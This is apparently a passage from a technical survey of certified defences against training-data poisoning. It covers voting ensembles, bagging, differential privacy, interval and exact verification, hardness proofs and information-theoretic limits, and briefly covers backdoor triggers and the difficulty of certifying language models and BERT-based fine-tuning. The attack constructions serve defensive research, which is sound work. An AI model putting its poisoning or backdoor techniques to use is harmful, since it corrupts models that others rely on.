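Estimating p by training thousands of networks on noisy labels would be slow, and the certificate would hold only with high probability. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid both problems by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. This lets the researchers bound p with a formula, so the certificates hold with certainty. A neural network can still supply the features, provided it learned them without the labels under attack.

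On CIFAR-10, a version for more than two labels correctly classified half of the test images, each with a certificate of at least 175 flips. Levine and Feizi later raised this number to 392 with features learned by the same method. On 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 81.3% of test images as correct under 23 flips. Without the defence, simple attacks with at most 23 flips changed more than 99% of the predictions. The noise reduced accuracy on clean data for the digits 1 and 7, where the smoothed classifier reached 94.5% and an undefended network reached 99.1%.

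The same idea can cover changes to the inputs if the defender randomises those too, and other researchers have applied it to backdoor triggers.

### Randomly drawn training sets

Bagging is an older method that trains many models on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved that bagging tolerates poisoning with any base learner. Each model trains on s examples drawn at random with replacement from the m training examples. The ideal ensemble outputs the label that a model trained on such a sample is most likely to predict.

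If the attacker replaces r examples, a random sample misses all of them with probability (1 − r/m)^s. The remaining samples contain poison, and in the worst case all their models switch from the winner to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if the winner's probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than

2 × [1 − (1 − r/m)^s].

With 60,000 training examples, 100 replacements and samples of 100, about 15.4% of samples contain poison, so a gap of 31 percentage points between the probabilities of the top two labels is enough to guarantee the prediction. For example, a label with a probability of 70% is safe against a runner-up with 20%. Jia and colleagues also proved that, up to small rounding effects, no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the base learner. Insertions and removals have similar formulas. A replacement counts as one change, rather than two as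 under partition and vote.

The defender cannot train a model on every possible sample, so Jia and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 1,000 models. Their certificates may therefore be wrong, but all the certificates for a test set of 10,000 images are correct with a probability of at least 99.9%. The learner abstains when the estimates do not clearly separate the two leading labels. The defender must draw the samples after the attack and independently of it, because an attacker who knew which examples would be drawn could concentrate the poison in them and make the estimates misleading.

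Bagging with samples of 100 digits certified that 91.1% of MNIST test images would be classified correctly despite 100 changes of any kind to the training set. Larger samples improve accuracy on clean data but are more likely to include poisoned examples, so the certified share falls faster as the number of changes grows.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that partition and vote certified more than 46% of test images as correct under 10 poisoned examples and about 34% under 20. Methods based on random samples certified less than 40% and 25%, respectively. The attack classes differ slightly, but both include insertions. Wang and colleagues also note that the 0.1% chance of an error applies to one test set of fixed size. A deployed system keeps certifying new inputs, so its total chance of issuing a false certificate grows.

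### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. It does so by limiting how much one training example can affect the result of training, which also limits what a poisoner can do. A randomised learner is differentially private with parameter ε if, for any two training sets S and S' that differ in one example and any collection A of model functions,

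Pr[the model trained on S' is in A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[the model trained on S is in A].

The probabilities are over the learner's random bits, and ε here is the privacy parameter, not an error level. With ε = 0.1, changing one example makes any training outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on loss under attack. Take any loss that is never negative. Its expected value can be written as an integral:

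expected loss = ∫ Pr[loss > a] da, with a running from 0 to infinity.

For each a, the models with a loss above a form a collection, so changing one example multiplies its probability by at most e^ε. The integral, and with it the expected loss, therefore grows by at most the same factor. Changing k examples one after another gives

expected loss after the attack ≤ e^(kε) · expected loss on the clean set.

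With ε = 0.1 and k = 16, the factor is about 4.95, so an expected loss of 2% can rise to about 10%. The bound also gives a minimum for the robustness at any threshold τ. Raising the expected loss fivefold, from 2% to τ = 10%, takes at least ln(5)/0.1 ≈ 16.1 changes, so at least 17. With 40 or more changes, the bound for the 0-1 loss exceeds 100% and is useless.

The majority learner shows that the bound cannot be improved in general. With 70 labels of 1 and 30 of 0, the 1s lead by 40. Suppose the learner adds noise z, with density proportional to e^(−|z|/20), to the lead and predicts 1 if the result is positive. Replacing one example changes the lead by at most 2, so the learner is differentially private with ε = 2/20 = 0.1. If 1 is the correct label, the learner errs with probability ½·e^(−2), or 6.8%, on the clean set. After k labels are flipped from 1 to 0, this probability is ½·e^(−(40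 − 2k)/20), which is exactly e^(0.1k) times as large. It reaches 18% after ten flips and 50% after twenty. The noise added for privacy makes the learner less accurate, since without it the learner would make no error on the clean set and would tolerate 19 flips.

#### Why the randomness must be private

Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything except the noise. If the noise is public, the bound can fail completely, because differential privacy constrains the probability of each outcome on each training set but not which random bits produce that outcome.

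An artificial learner could use its random bits and the whole training set to compute a number from 1 to 100, with all 100 numbers equally likely for every training set. It predicts the wrong label if the number is 100 and the right one otherwise. Its expected loss is 1% whatever the training data, so it is differentially private with ε = 0, and an attacker who doesn't know the random bits cannot raise the loss. An attacker who knows the bits can try different changes to one training example until the number is 100. If each change acts like a new random draw, 500 attempts succeed with a probability above 99%. The conversion that Chornomaz and colleagues proved for problems with two labels would remove this weakness, but only by replacing the learner with a different one.

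#### Weaker privacy and single predictions

Private training of neural networks usually satisfies only a weaker definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Ma and colleagues extended their bound to this case for losses of at most C. Each changed example multiplies the expected loss by at most e^ε and adds at most Cδ. With δ = 0.00001, ε = 0.1, k = 16 and the 0-1 loss, the Cδ terms add less than 0.04 percentage points in total. This version gives no guarantee for unbounded losses, because a very rare outcome can have an enormous loss.

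According to *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023), differential privacy protects an overall measure such as accuracy, while partition and vote protects each prediction. Differential privacy can also protect a single prediction, because the loss in the bound may be the loss on one test example. A defender can also certify the label that a private learner is most likely to predict. If that label has a probability of 60% and the runner-up has 10%, k changes can at worst lower the first to 60%·e^(−kε) and raise the second to 10%·e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, the label remains the most likely one for up to eight changes. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) derives such certificates for models that many users train together, with the number of malicious users as the budget.

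The bound's exponential growth seriously limits its use in practice. Jia and colleagues compared methods on images of the digits 1 and 7 with 50 poisoned examples. Bagging certified 96.95% of test images as correct, while a differentially private learner with ε = 0.3 had a certified accuracy of zero. With these values, the bound's factor is e^(50 × 0.3) = e^15, or about 3.3 million, even without the δ terms. The private learner might still classify images correctly under attack. When Ma and colleagues attacked private learners, attacks that could change enough examples worked, but they did less damage than the bound allows. Stronger attacks or a better bound might narrow that gap.

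### Differences in scope and cost

| Method | Changes covered | What the guarantee limits | When it holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote | Insertions, removals and replacements | Changes to each prediction | Always | Each model sees little data |
| EnsembleCert | Label flips | Changes to each prediction | Always, if the costs for each model are valid | Computing those costs |
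| Smoothing over labels | Label flips | Changes to each prediction | Always, for linear classifiers | Fixed features and noisy labels |
| Bagging | Insertions, removals and replacements | Changes to each prediction | With a chosen probability, such as 99.9% | Small samples and about 1,000 models |
| Differential privacy | Insertions, removals and replacements | Expected value of any non-negative loss | On average over private noise | Noise in training |

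All of these methods except differential privacy certify that a predicted label stays the same. Combined with correct test labels, their certificates bound the targeted 0-1 loss at the threshold τ = 1. They do not limit how far an attacker can shift a model's probabilities, so they give no useful bound on the log loss. The differential privacy bound covers every threshold and every non-negative loss, including averages over a test set. But if the loss is unbounded, its expected value on clean data must be finite for the bound to be useful, and the defender has to estimate that value from data the attacker could not alter.

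The voting certificates also cover attackers who alter the test input with a backdoor trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this requires assuming the trigger would fail if the training data were clean.

Training an ensemble can take less computation than the number of models suggests. Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 models on parts of MNIST in less than seven hours, at about 20 seconds per model on one graphics processor, and the models can be trained in parallel. Smoothing over labels takes little more time than fitting an ordinary linear classifier. However, a voting ensemble must run all its models for every prediction, which matters for a large neural network with many users.

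The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid, because limiting the influence of each example means learning less from it. A base learner that needs fewer examples reduces this loss and allows the training set to be split into more parts. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if it uses the most data-efficient learner, but this depends on an unproved conjecture.

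## Guarantees from analysing how one model is trained

Voting, added noise and differential privacy all change the learner so that single examples matter less. A defender can instead keep one training procedure and calculate which models it could return from any training set poisoned within the limits. This avoids training an ensemble, but the calculation has to track how the changed data affects every training step, and each step depends on all the steps before it.

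### Average loss after removing outliers

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives an early result of this kind, modelling untargeted attacks as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker sees m clean examples, knows the defender's algorithm, and adds ηm examples of any kind. The defender discards every example outside a permitted region and fits the model with the lowest total loss on the rest. The defender's loss is that model's population loss.

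Two filters define the permitted region. One discards examples that lie too far from the mean of their class. The other does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class means.

To bound the damage, Steinhardt and colleagues replace the population loss with the average loss on the clean examples. The rest of the argument is the one behind the hinge-loss bound of Suya and colleagues, except that it compares the trained model with any parameter value θ and not only with the clean model. For every θ, the worst-case population loss is at most about

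(average clean loss of θ) + η × (highest loss of θ on any permitted example).

Suppose η = 0.3. A θ with a clean loss of 0.02 and a highest loss of 2 gives a bound of 0.62. Another θ with a clean loss of 0.05 and a highest loss of 0.1 gives 0.08. Both bounds hold, so Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest bound.

The search also produces an attack. At each step, the algorithm finds the permitted example on which the current θ has the highest loss and adjusts θ to lower the bound. The examples found over ηm steps form a poisoned set. For convex losses, such as the hinge loss of a linear classifier, the total training loss under this attack approaches the upper bound as the number of steps grows. A defender can therefore judge how loose the bound on the total is from the remaining gap between the two.

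Even with 30% added poison, the bound limited the error to 7% on images of the digits 1 and 7 and to 10% on photographs of dogs and fish, and no attack that the researchers tried raised the error above 4% on either dataset. On 25,000 IMDB reviews, however, 3% added poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have almost 90,000 word features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker has many choices of poison within the permitted region.

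The bound is approximate because it depends on two assumptions:

- The average loss on the clean training set is close to the population loss. Overfitting can break this assumption.
- The clean examples that the filter discards would have made little difference to the model.

The filter in these experiments also used the true class means, which a real defender does not know. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the means from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poison raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs. The poison moved the estimated means, which changed the filter so that it accepted examples the original would have rejected. With at most 5% poison, the digits remained safe. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the bound to test a defence at the design stage, since computing it requires clean data.

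### Carrying an interval through each training step

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so an analysis that assumes training reaches the minimum does not apply to them. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues instead follow the gradient steps taken during training. For each parameter, they keep an interval containing every value an attacker could have produced so far. At each step, they bound the gradient over all parameters in these intervals and all permitted changes to the current batch, then update both ends of each interval.

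For example, suppose a model with a single parameter θ predicts θx, and every clean training example has x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient on one example is θ − y. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, and each step uses four new examples. The attacker may change one label in each batch by up to 0.4, so the batch's mean label lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

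In the first step, the average gradient lies between −1.1 and −0.9, so the new θ lies between 0.45 and 0.55. In the second step, the gradient lies between 0.45 − 1.1 = −0.65 and 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35. The lower end of the interval for θ moves up by the smallest possible amount, to 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.625, and the upper end moves up by the largest, to 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.875.

| Steps | θ without an attack | Values an attacker can really reach | Computed interval |
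|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.788 to 0.963 | 0.638 to 1.113 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.899 to 1.099 | −4.67 to 6.67 |

The computed interval is valid at every step, but it soon becomes too wide to be useful. A gradient of −0.35 occurs only if θ is 0.55, yet the calculation applies it to a θ of 0.45. Each step widens the interval by combining values of θ and the gradient that cannot occur together, and the next step starts from this wider interval. Actual training pulls θ back towards the mean label, so the range an attacker can reach never becomes wider than 0.2.

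Once training ends, the defender bounds the model's output over the whole interval. For the input x = 2, the output after two steps lies between 1.25 and 1.75. If the user accepts any output from 1 to 2 (a safe set in the earlier sense), this bound certifies the output. After three steps the computed range is 1.28 to 2.23, so the output can no longer be certified, although the real range, 1.58 to 1.93, is still acceptable. For a classifier, a certificate requires the lowest possible score of the predicted label to exceed the highest possible score of every other label.

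The bounds are even looser for networks with many parameters, because the calculation picks the most damaging examples separately for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. The bounds also tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. A larger batch helps because the same number of poisoned examples has less effect on the average gradient.

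Their budget n applies to each batch, which makes comparisons with other certificates difficult. A certificate for n examples per batch covers every attacker who can change n examples in total, but it also covers attackers who change n in every batch, and this extra protection widens the intervals.

With the calculation included, training usually takes less than twice as long. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues used it when fine-tuning a small image network on retinal scans, where they retrained one layer to recognise a disease missing from the earlier training data. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. When the attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 labels per batch were open to attack. Their largest network predicts steering angles from road images, and they retrained only its last few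 layers.

In a comparison on handwritten digits, the intervals gave better certificates than smoothing over labels when few labels were flipped, but they never beat partition and vote, which used 3,000 models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the intervals can become vacuous within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, because the bounds on the usual multi-class loss are particularly loose.

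### Verifying decision trees

Decision-tree learning is easier to follow because it depends mainly on counts. The learner picks the yes-or-no question that best separates the labels, splits the training set by the answer, and repeats this on each part. Drews and colleagues represent every training set the attacker might have started from by the pair of the received examples and the number n of them that may be poison. They then run the learner on this pair.

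In their example with 13 training examples, the best question is whether the input is at most 10. Nine examples satisfy it, seven white and two black. If up to two of the nine are poison, the true share of white examples is between 5/7 and 1. The tool, Antidote, computes 5/9 to 1 because it combines the smallest possible number of white examples with the largest possible total. The same kind of impossible pairing widens the parameter intervals. It doesn't affect the result here, since the share of black examples is at most 2/7 and white has the larger share in every case.

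Poison can also change which question the learner selects, so Antidote computes an interval for each question's score and keeps every question that might be the best. It can merge the resulting training sets into one description, which is fast but imprecise, or track them separately, which takes more time and memory. To save work, it follows only the branch the test input would take.

Drews and colleagues tested depth-two decision trees on images of the digits 1 and 7. They proved that the predictions for 38 of 100 test images would stay the same if up to 64 training images were poison. Each successful proof took about 800 seconds on average and covered about 10^174 possible training sets. Fewer proofs succeeded with deeper trees or larger poisoning budgets. A failed proof leaves open whether poisoning could change the prediction, because the certificates are sound but not exact.

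### Exact answers for a complete training run

An exact analysis must never combine values that cannot occur together. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues ensure this by writing the attack, the training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. Each training example gets a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker changes it, and equations tie every gradient and parameter to the values from the previous step. A mixed-integer solver, a program for problems that combine yes-or-no choices with ordinary numbers, then searches for the most damaging attack.

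Each attack the solver finds gives a lower bound on the most damage an attack can do, and the solver reduces an upper bound by ruling out groups of choices. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has both an optimal attack and an exact certificate. If it reaches the one-hour limit for a problem first, the upper bound is still a sound certificate.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues experimented only with linear models. In a test on 80 measurements of iris flowers, they let an attacker replace eight examples. Tightening the equations lowered the upper limit faster but hardly helped to find better attacks. A separate search, which retrained the model on many candidate sets, found strong attacks quickly. Combining the two techniques substantially reduced the time needed to reach an exact answer.

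For label flips, that search can sometimes settle the question alone by trying every possible set of flips. With 100 labels and at most four flips, there are about 4.1 million sets, which is manageable for a small linear model. Allowing a fifth flip raises the number to about 79 million.

"Exact" here refers to a real, finite training run, though only for one random seed. Even so, the exact method was useful in these small experiments, while the existing interval methods certified none of the test predictions in any of them.

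### Exact answers for infinitely wide networks

Another way to avoid following each gradient step is to study networks for which training has a simpler description. As the layers of a neural network become wider, its training behaves more and more like that of a kernel method, which predicts by comparing the test input with each training example. For labels of −1 and +1, the prediction is the sign of

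Σ αᵢ · yᵢ · Q(xᵢ, x),

where Q measures how similarly the network treats two inputs during training, and αᵢ is the weight that training gives to example i. A label flip changes yᵢ directly, and it may also change all the weights.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, used this description to derive the first exact poisoning certificates for neural networks. For a network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large output weights, the αᵢ solve a convex problem. They replaced that problem with the conditions every solution must satisfy, expressed exactly with linear equations and binary variables. A mixed-integer solver can then find the worst label flips. An earlier paper, *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), applied the same idea to poisoned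 inputs, but its certificates are not exact.

"Exact" here refers to a network of infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the output differs from the kernel prediction by on the order of (ln w)/√w, with probability approaching 1 as w grows. A certificate for the infinite network may therefore be wrong for a finite one if the prediction is close to the boundary or the network is too narrow.

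Sabanayagam and colleagues tested graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using information from neighbouring nodes. These datasets often have few labels, which suits their method because the computation it needs grows steeply with the number of labels. In a small social network of karate club members, flipping one label reduced the accuracy of a common type of graph neural network by 50%.

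They also computed exact certificates against untargeted attacks on whole test sets. The worst-case accuracy of most networks fell at first and then levelled off over a middle range of budgets, a pattern that earlier attacks had not revealed. It would be hard to establish this pattern with certificates that are sound but not exact, because the levelling off could then come from a loose bound.

#### When sorting is enough

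The solver handles at most a few hundred labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues removed this limit by using strong regularisation. The weights αᵢ cannot exceed a user-chosen constant C. If C is small enough, every αᵢ equals C whatever the labels are. This happens exactly when, for each training example, the absolute values of Q between it and all the training examples add up to at most 1/C.

The prediction is then a weighted vote in which the weights do not depend on the labels. Suppose five training examples contribute 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 to the winning label, for a total of 2.0. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the total falls by twice that contribution. Flipping the largest contribution leaves 0.2, and flipping the next makes the total negative, so the prediction has robustness 2 and tolerates one flip. In general, the smallest successful attack flips the labels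 with the largest contributions first, so finding it takes little more than sorting. If all the contributions have the same size, this learner is the majority learner.

The method works for all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It certified correct predictions for some test images against as many as 1,000 label flips, while partition and vote with 1,000 parts cannot certify more than 500. A single model trained on all the data also had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of such models trained on parts, which is why Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether partitioning always helps. (EnsembleCert, described earlier, uses the same calculation inside each part.)

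The result is less general than "exact certificates for neural networks" may suggest. The images first passed through a feature extractor trained without labels, as in the label-flip experiments of Levine and Feizi. The network then applied to these features had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so for a given training set it computed a linear function of them. Strong regularisation can also reduce accuracy on clean data, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy remained competitive.

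#### Graph networks with more labels

The most recent work on graph networks gives up exactness. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exact method of Sabanayagam and colleagues handles only 100 to 200 training labels, fewer than in the smallest dataset the paper set out to certify. Gosch, Chen and colleagues returned to partition and vote, which works for networks of ordinary width and also covers changes to the links between nodes.

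Dividing a small number of labels can reduce accuracy. On the citation network Cora-ML, splitting the labels into 80 parts lowered it from about 79% to about 40%. Gosch and colleagues let each part's model add its most confident guesses as extra labels and spread labels to neighbouring nodes, which typically restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%. The certificates remain valid because each part generates its extra labels without using labels from any other part.

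### Why exact answers are hard in general

For some definitions of robustness, there is probably no way to encode the problem so that exact answers can always be computed quickly. Gupta and colleagues, for example, use the fewest label flips that would let some linear classifier fit the data and give the label the attacker wants. In November 2025 they published a proof that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed attack quickly, but an algorithm that always found the answer quickly would also give fast solutions to many other problems for which none is known.

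The proof starts from one of those problems, called vertex cover. Given points joined by lines, the task is to find the smallest set of points that touches every line. For a triangle the answer is two corners. The proof turns the triangle into training data:

- Each corner becomes an example with a feature of its own and the label −.
- Each side becomes an example with the features of its two corners plus one extra feature, and the label +.
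- The test input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants the label −.

Consider a classifier that adds up the weights of the features present and predicts − if the sum is negative. The attacker needs the extra feature to have a negative weight. A side can then keep its label + only if at least one of its corners has a positive weight, which requires the attacker to flip that corner's label. Flipping the side's own label instead would not reduce the number of flips, because flipping one of its corners also takes one flip. The attack with the fewest flips therefore flips the labels of a smallest set of corners that touches every side, which in this example contains two corners.

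The published construction has a gap because it also lets the classifier add a constant to the sum. With a weight of 1 for every feature and a constant of −2, the classifier fits all the clean labels and already labels the test input −, so the attacker needs no flips. Adding an all-zero example labelled +, repeated more times than there are corners, rules out negative constants and makes the argument work.

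NP-completeness is a worst-case result for this particular definition, and it does not apply to every learner. For the strongly regularised kernel method, sorting was enough. The results differ because Gupta and colleagues consider every linear classifier that an unknown training procedure might return.

They compute two bounds instead. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, find the exact number of flips for each part with a mixed-integer solver, and add up the results. The sum is a lower bound because one classifier for the whole set makes at least as many errors on each part as the best classifier for that part. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the wanted label, train a classifier, and count its errors on the original data.

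| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 4s | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Movie review sentences, BERT features | 6,920 | 0.00 | 1,142 |
| Emotion in text, BERT features | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 |
| Census records | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

On average, each upper bound took less than two minutes to compute and each lower bound less than four. The gap between them is usually wide. On 11 of the 15 datasets, the average lower bound was below one flip. A linear classifier can easily fit a small part with many features, whatever the attacker wants, so such a part often adds nothing to the sum.

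An upper bound does not guarantee that an attack will work on a particular learner either. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had found and retrained the model, the share of test inputs that received the intended label ranged from 17% on the handwritten digits to nearly 100% on a set of tweets.

### Exactness, scale and generality

| Method | Learner | Changes covered | Most training examples | Result |
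|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Outlier filter and linear classifier | Additions | 25,000 | Approximate bound on average loss |
| Sosnin, Müller and colleagues | Any gradient-based training | All kinds, with clipping for arbitrary examples | Batches of up to 10,000 | Sound bound for one seed |
| Drews and colleagues | Small decision trees | Additions | 13,007 | Sound certificate |
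| Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues | Linear models in the experiments | Label changes, input changes and replacements | 320 | Exact for one seed |
| Sabanayagam and colleagues | Infinitely wide networks | Label flips | A few hundred | Exact at infinite width |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | Infinitely wide, strongly regularised networks | Label flips | 60,000 | Exact at infinite width |
| Gupta and colleagues | Any linear classifier | Label flips | 80,136 | Lower and upper bounds |

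None of these methods gives exact answers for ordinary neural networks trained on large datasets. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues can in principle encode a network of any shape, but they obtained exact answers only for linear models and a few hundred examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues can handle tens of thousands of examples because their learner depends on the labels in an unusually simple way. Parameter intervals work for ordinary networks and need only modest computation, but they often give a bound too weak to use.

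Large language models are far too complex for all these methods. They have billions of parameters in dozens of layers and choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position. Their depth, long training runs and losses over many classes make parameter intervals widen fastest. A mixed-integer encoding would need variables for every parameter at every training step. The kernel calculation assumes infinite width and a fixed set of labels, whereas a language model learns from text that serves as both input and label.

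Fine-tuning is a more realistic target, because a defender can hold most of a network fixed and analyse only the layers that change. The retinal-scan and steering experiments did this, as did the text experiments of Gupta and colleagues, who put a linear classifier on top of BERT, a small language model from 2018. These certificates do not cover poison in the data that trained the fixed layers.

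## How much poisoning any learner can tolerate

A better learner might have larger certificates than those described so far, but some limits apply to every learner, however much data and computing time it has. As in the earlier example with 50 labels of each kind, an attacker can make the training data look the same under two different truths, so no learner can be right in both cases.

### Two targets that look the same

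Kearns and Li used this idea to find a limit for malicious noise, in which each training example comes from the attacker with probability η. Their argument uses two inputs, u and v, and two hypotheses that agree about u and disagree about v. Suppose η is 20%, v makes up 25% of the clean distribution, and u makes up the rest. Out of 100 training examples, about 80 are clean, and 20 of those are copies of v with its correct label. The attacker uses the other 20 examples to submit v with the wrong label. Whichever hypothesis is true, the learner receives about 60 copies of u and 20 copies of v with each label. Any fixed prediction for v is wrong under one of the two hypotheses, which gives an error of 25%.

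The attack works when the attacker's copies of v match the clean ones in number. If v has probability p, this means (1 − η)p = η, or p = η/(1 − η). A learner that returns a deterministic model function therefore cannot guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). Solving for η gives the usual form of the limit: an error of ε requires a noise rate below

ε / (1 + ε).

For an error of 10%, the noise rate must be below about 9.1%. More data does not help, because the two hypotheses produce identical distributions of training examples. The limit applies to every non-trivial class, meaning one that contains two such hypotheses.

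Learning also takes more examples as the noise rate approaches the limit. Let Δ be the gap between the limit and the actual noise rate. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that, when Δ is small and the VC dimension d is large enough, a learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors needs at least dε/Δ² examples on some distributions, so halving Δ quadruples this lower bound.

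The limit is lower for nasty noise because the attacker can choose which examples to corrupt. In the same example, v can now make up 2η, or 40%, of the distribution. The attacker finds the roughly 40 copies of v and changes the labels of half of them, which uses the whole budget of 20. The learner again sees equal numbers of each label and risks an error of 40%. Bshouty and colleagues proved that no learner for a non-trivial class can guarantee an error below 2η. They also proved that, given enough examples, a learner can achieve any error above 2η for a class with finite VC dimension.

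Both arguments assume the learner must commit to one label for v. If it tosses a fair coin for v instead, its expected error is 12.5% under malicious noise and 20% under this particular nasty attack. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) works out how much randomised predictions help in general.

| Noise | Lowest error with fixed predictions | Lowest expected error with randomised predictions |
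|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | Half of η/(1 − η) |
| Nasty | 2η | 3η/2, or η if the learner knows the input distribution |
| Nasty, label changes only | 2η | η |

The error in the middle row is 3η/2, rather than the η achieved with the coin toss, because a nasty attacker can do more than change labels, and a learner that doesn't know how common each input really is cannot fully correct for this. The conversion by Blanc and colleagues, mentioned earlier, turns a learner with error e under malicious noise into one with error of about e(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Setting e to half of η/(1 − η) gives 3η/2, and Blanc proved that no learner can do better on every distribution. Trustworthy unlabelled data can therefore lower the best possible error by a third, from 3η/2 to η.

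A learner can sometimes get the benefit of randomised predictions without randomness at test time. If no single input has a noticeable probability, the learner can choose each input's label at random once, keep those labels, and get nearly the same error from a deterministic model function. The table's limits for fixed predictions therefore apply only when some inputs are common, as v is.

### Targeted attacks with a shrinking share of poison

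For targeted attacks, Gao and colleagues let the budget b(m) depend on the number of training examples m. A hypothesis class is learnable under targeted poisoning if a single learner meets the realizable PAC standard for the targeted poisoning risk, meaning that with enough data this risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Since ε can be as small as the user likes, this definition can be met only if the attacker's share of the data, b(m)/m, shrinks towards zero as m grows. Even an untargeted attacker with 1% of the examples can keep the error of a deterministic model function at 2%. Gao and colleagues proved that if the share does shrink towards zero, any class that is PAC learnable on clean data is also learnable under targeted poisoning, with certificates that are valid on every training set.

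Their learner uses partition and vote with about √(mb) parts of about √(m/b) examples each. Suppose the budget b is √m. With 10,000 training examples, the attacker can change 100, and the learner trains 1,000 models on 10 examples each. If each change affects one part, at most 10% of the models are trained on poisoned data. With 100 million examples, the attacker can change 10,000, and the learner trains a million models on 100 examples each. At most 1% of the models are then trained on poisoned data, and each model is also more accurate because it has ten times as much data.

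The targeted error stays low if the models are accurate and only a small share of them are poisoned. Suppose the models have an average clean error of 5% and the attacker controls 10% of them. To win the vote on a test input, the attacker needs at least 40% of the models to be wrong about it already. If that were true of more than 12.5% of inputs, the average error would exceed 0.4 × 12.5% = 5%. The targeted error is therefore at most 12.5%. As m grows, the models' error and the poisoned share both tend to zero, so this bound does too.

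The vote may return a function outside the hypothesis class. A learner that must stay inside the class can instead train one model on a random sample of √(m/b) examples. In the case with 100 million examples, this sample contains 100 and has at most a 1% chance of including a poisoned one. However, this method works only if the attacker does not know which examples the learner will draw, and it gives no certificates.

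### Targeted attacks with a constant share of poison

Gao and colleagues' result that accurate learners can have a targeted error close to 100% holds for any fixed share of poison. Their proof uses linear classifiers in three dimensions, each with a plane through the origin as its boundary. The inputs lie on two horizontal circles, one above the origin and one below. Inputs on the upper circle have the label +1 and those on the lower circle have −1, so a horizontal plane classifies them all correctly.

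The attacker picks a short arc around the test input and a matching arc on the opposite side of the other circle, then flips every label in both. Each arc has a probability of η/3, so the flips use about two thirds of the budget. A tilted plane fits the altered labels perfectly, so the poisoned data looks exactly like clean data from a problem where that plane is the right answer. A learner that would solve that problem accurately must mislabel the test input.

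A learner that can return any function could follow the flipped labels in most of the arc but keep the original label at its centre. To prevent this, the attacker places the arc at random so that the test input could be anywhere inside it. If the learner's error on the tilted problem is at most 1% of the arc's probability, the learner can keep the original label on at most 1% of the arc, and the attack succeeds on about 99% of test inputs. The attacker can do this by poisoning any fixed share of the data, however small.

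#### An error proportional to the budget

The next result seems to contradict this one. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) proves that in the realizable setting, some deterministic learner keeps the targeted error on the order of dη, where d is the VC dimension. For the planes in three dimensions, d is 3, so with 0.1% poison, dη is only 0.3%.

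This learner also uses partition and vote, but each part contains about 1/(7η) examples, however large the training set is. With η = 0.1% and 100,000 training examples, there are 700 parts of about 143 examples each. The attacker can change 100 examples, which reach at most a seventh of the parts. The attack can therefore succeed on an input only if more than a third of the models would already be wrong there without it. The fraction of inputs where that happens is at most three times the models' average error. The best known learners have an expected error of about d/143 after 143 clean examples, or roughly 7dη, so the bound is about 21dη. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, and their proof gives 42dη, or 12.6% for the planes.

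The two results are compatible because they concern learners with different errors on clean data. The attack on the two circles succeeds against learners whose clean error falls far below η. Each model in the vote is trained on at most about 1/(7η) examples, so the guarantee on its clean error stays on the order of dη however large the training set grows.

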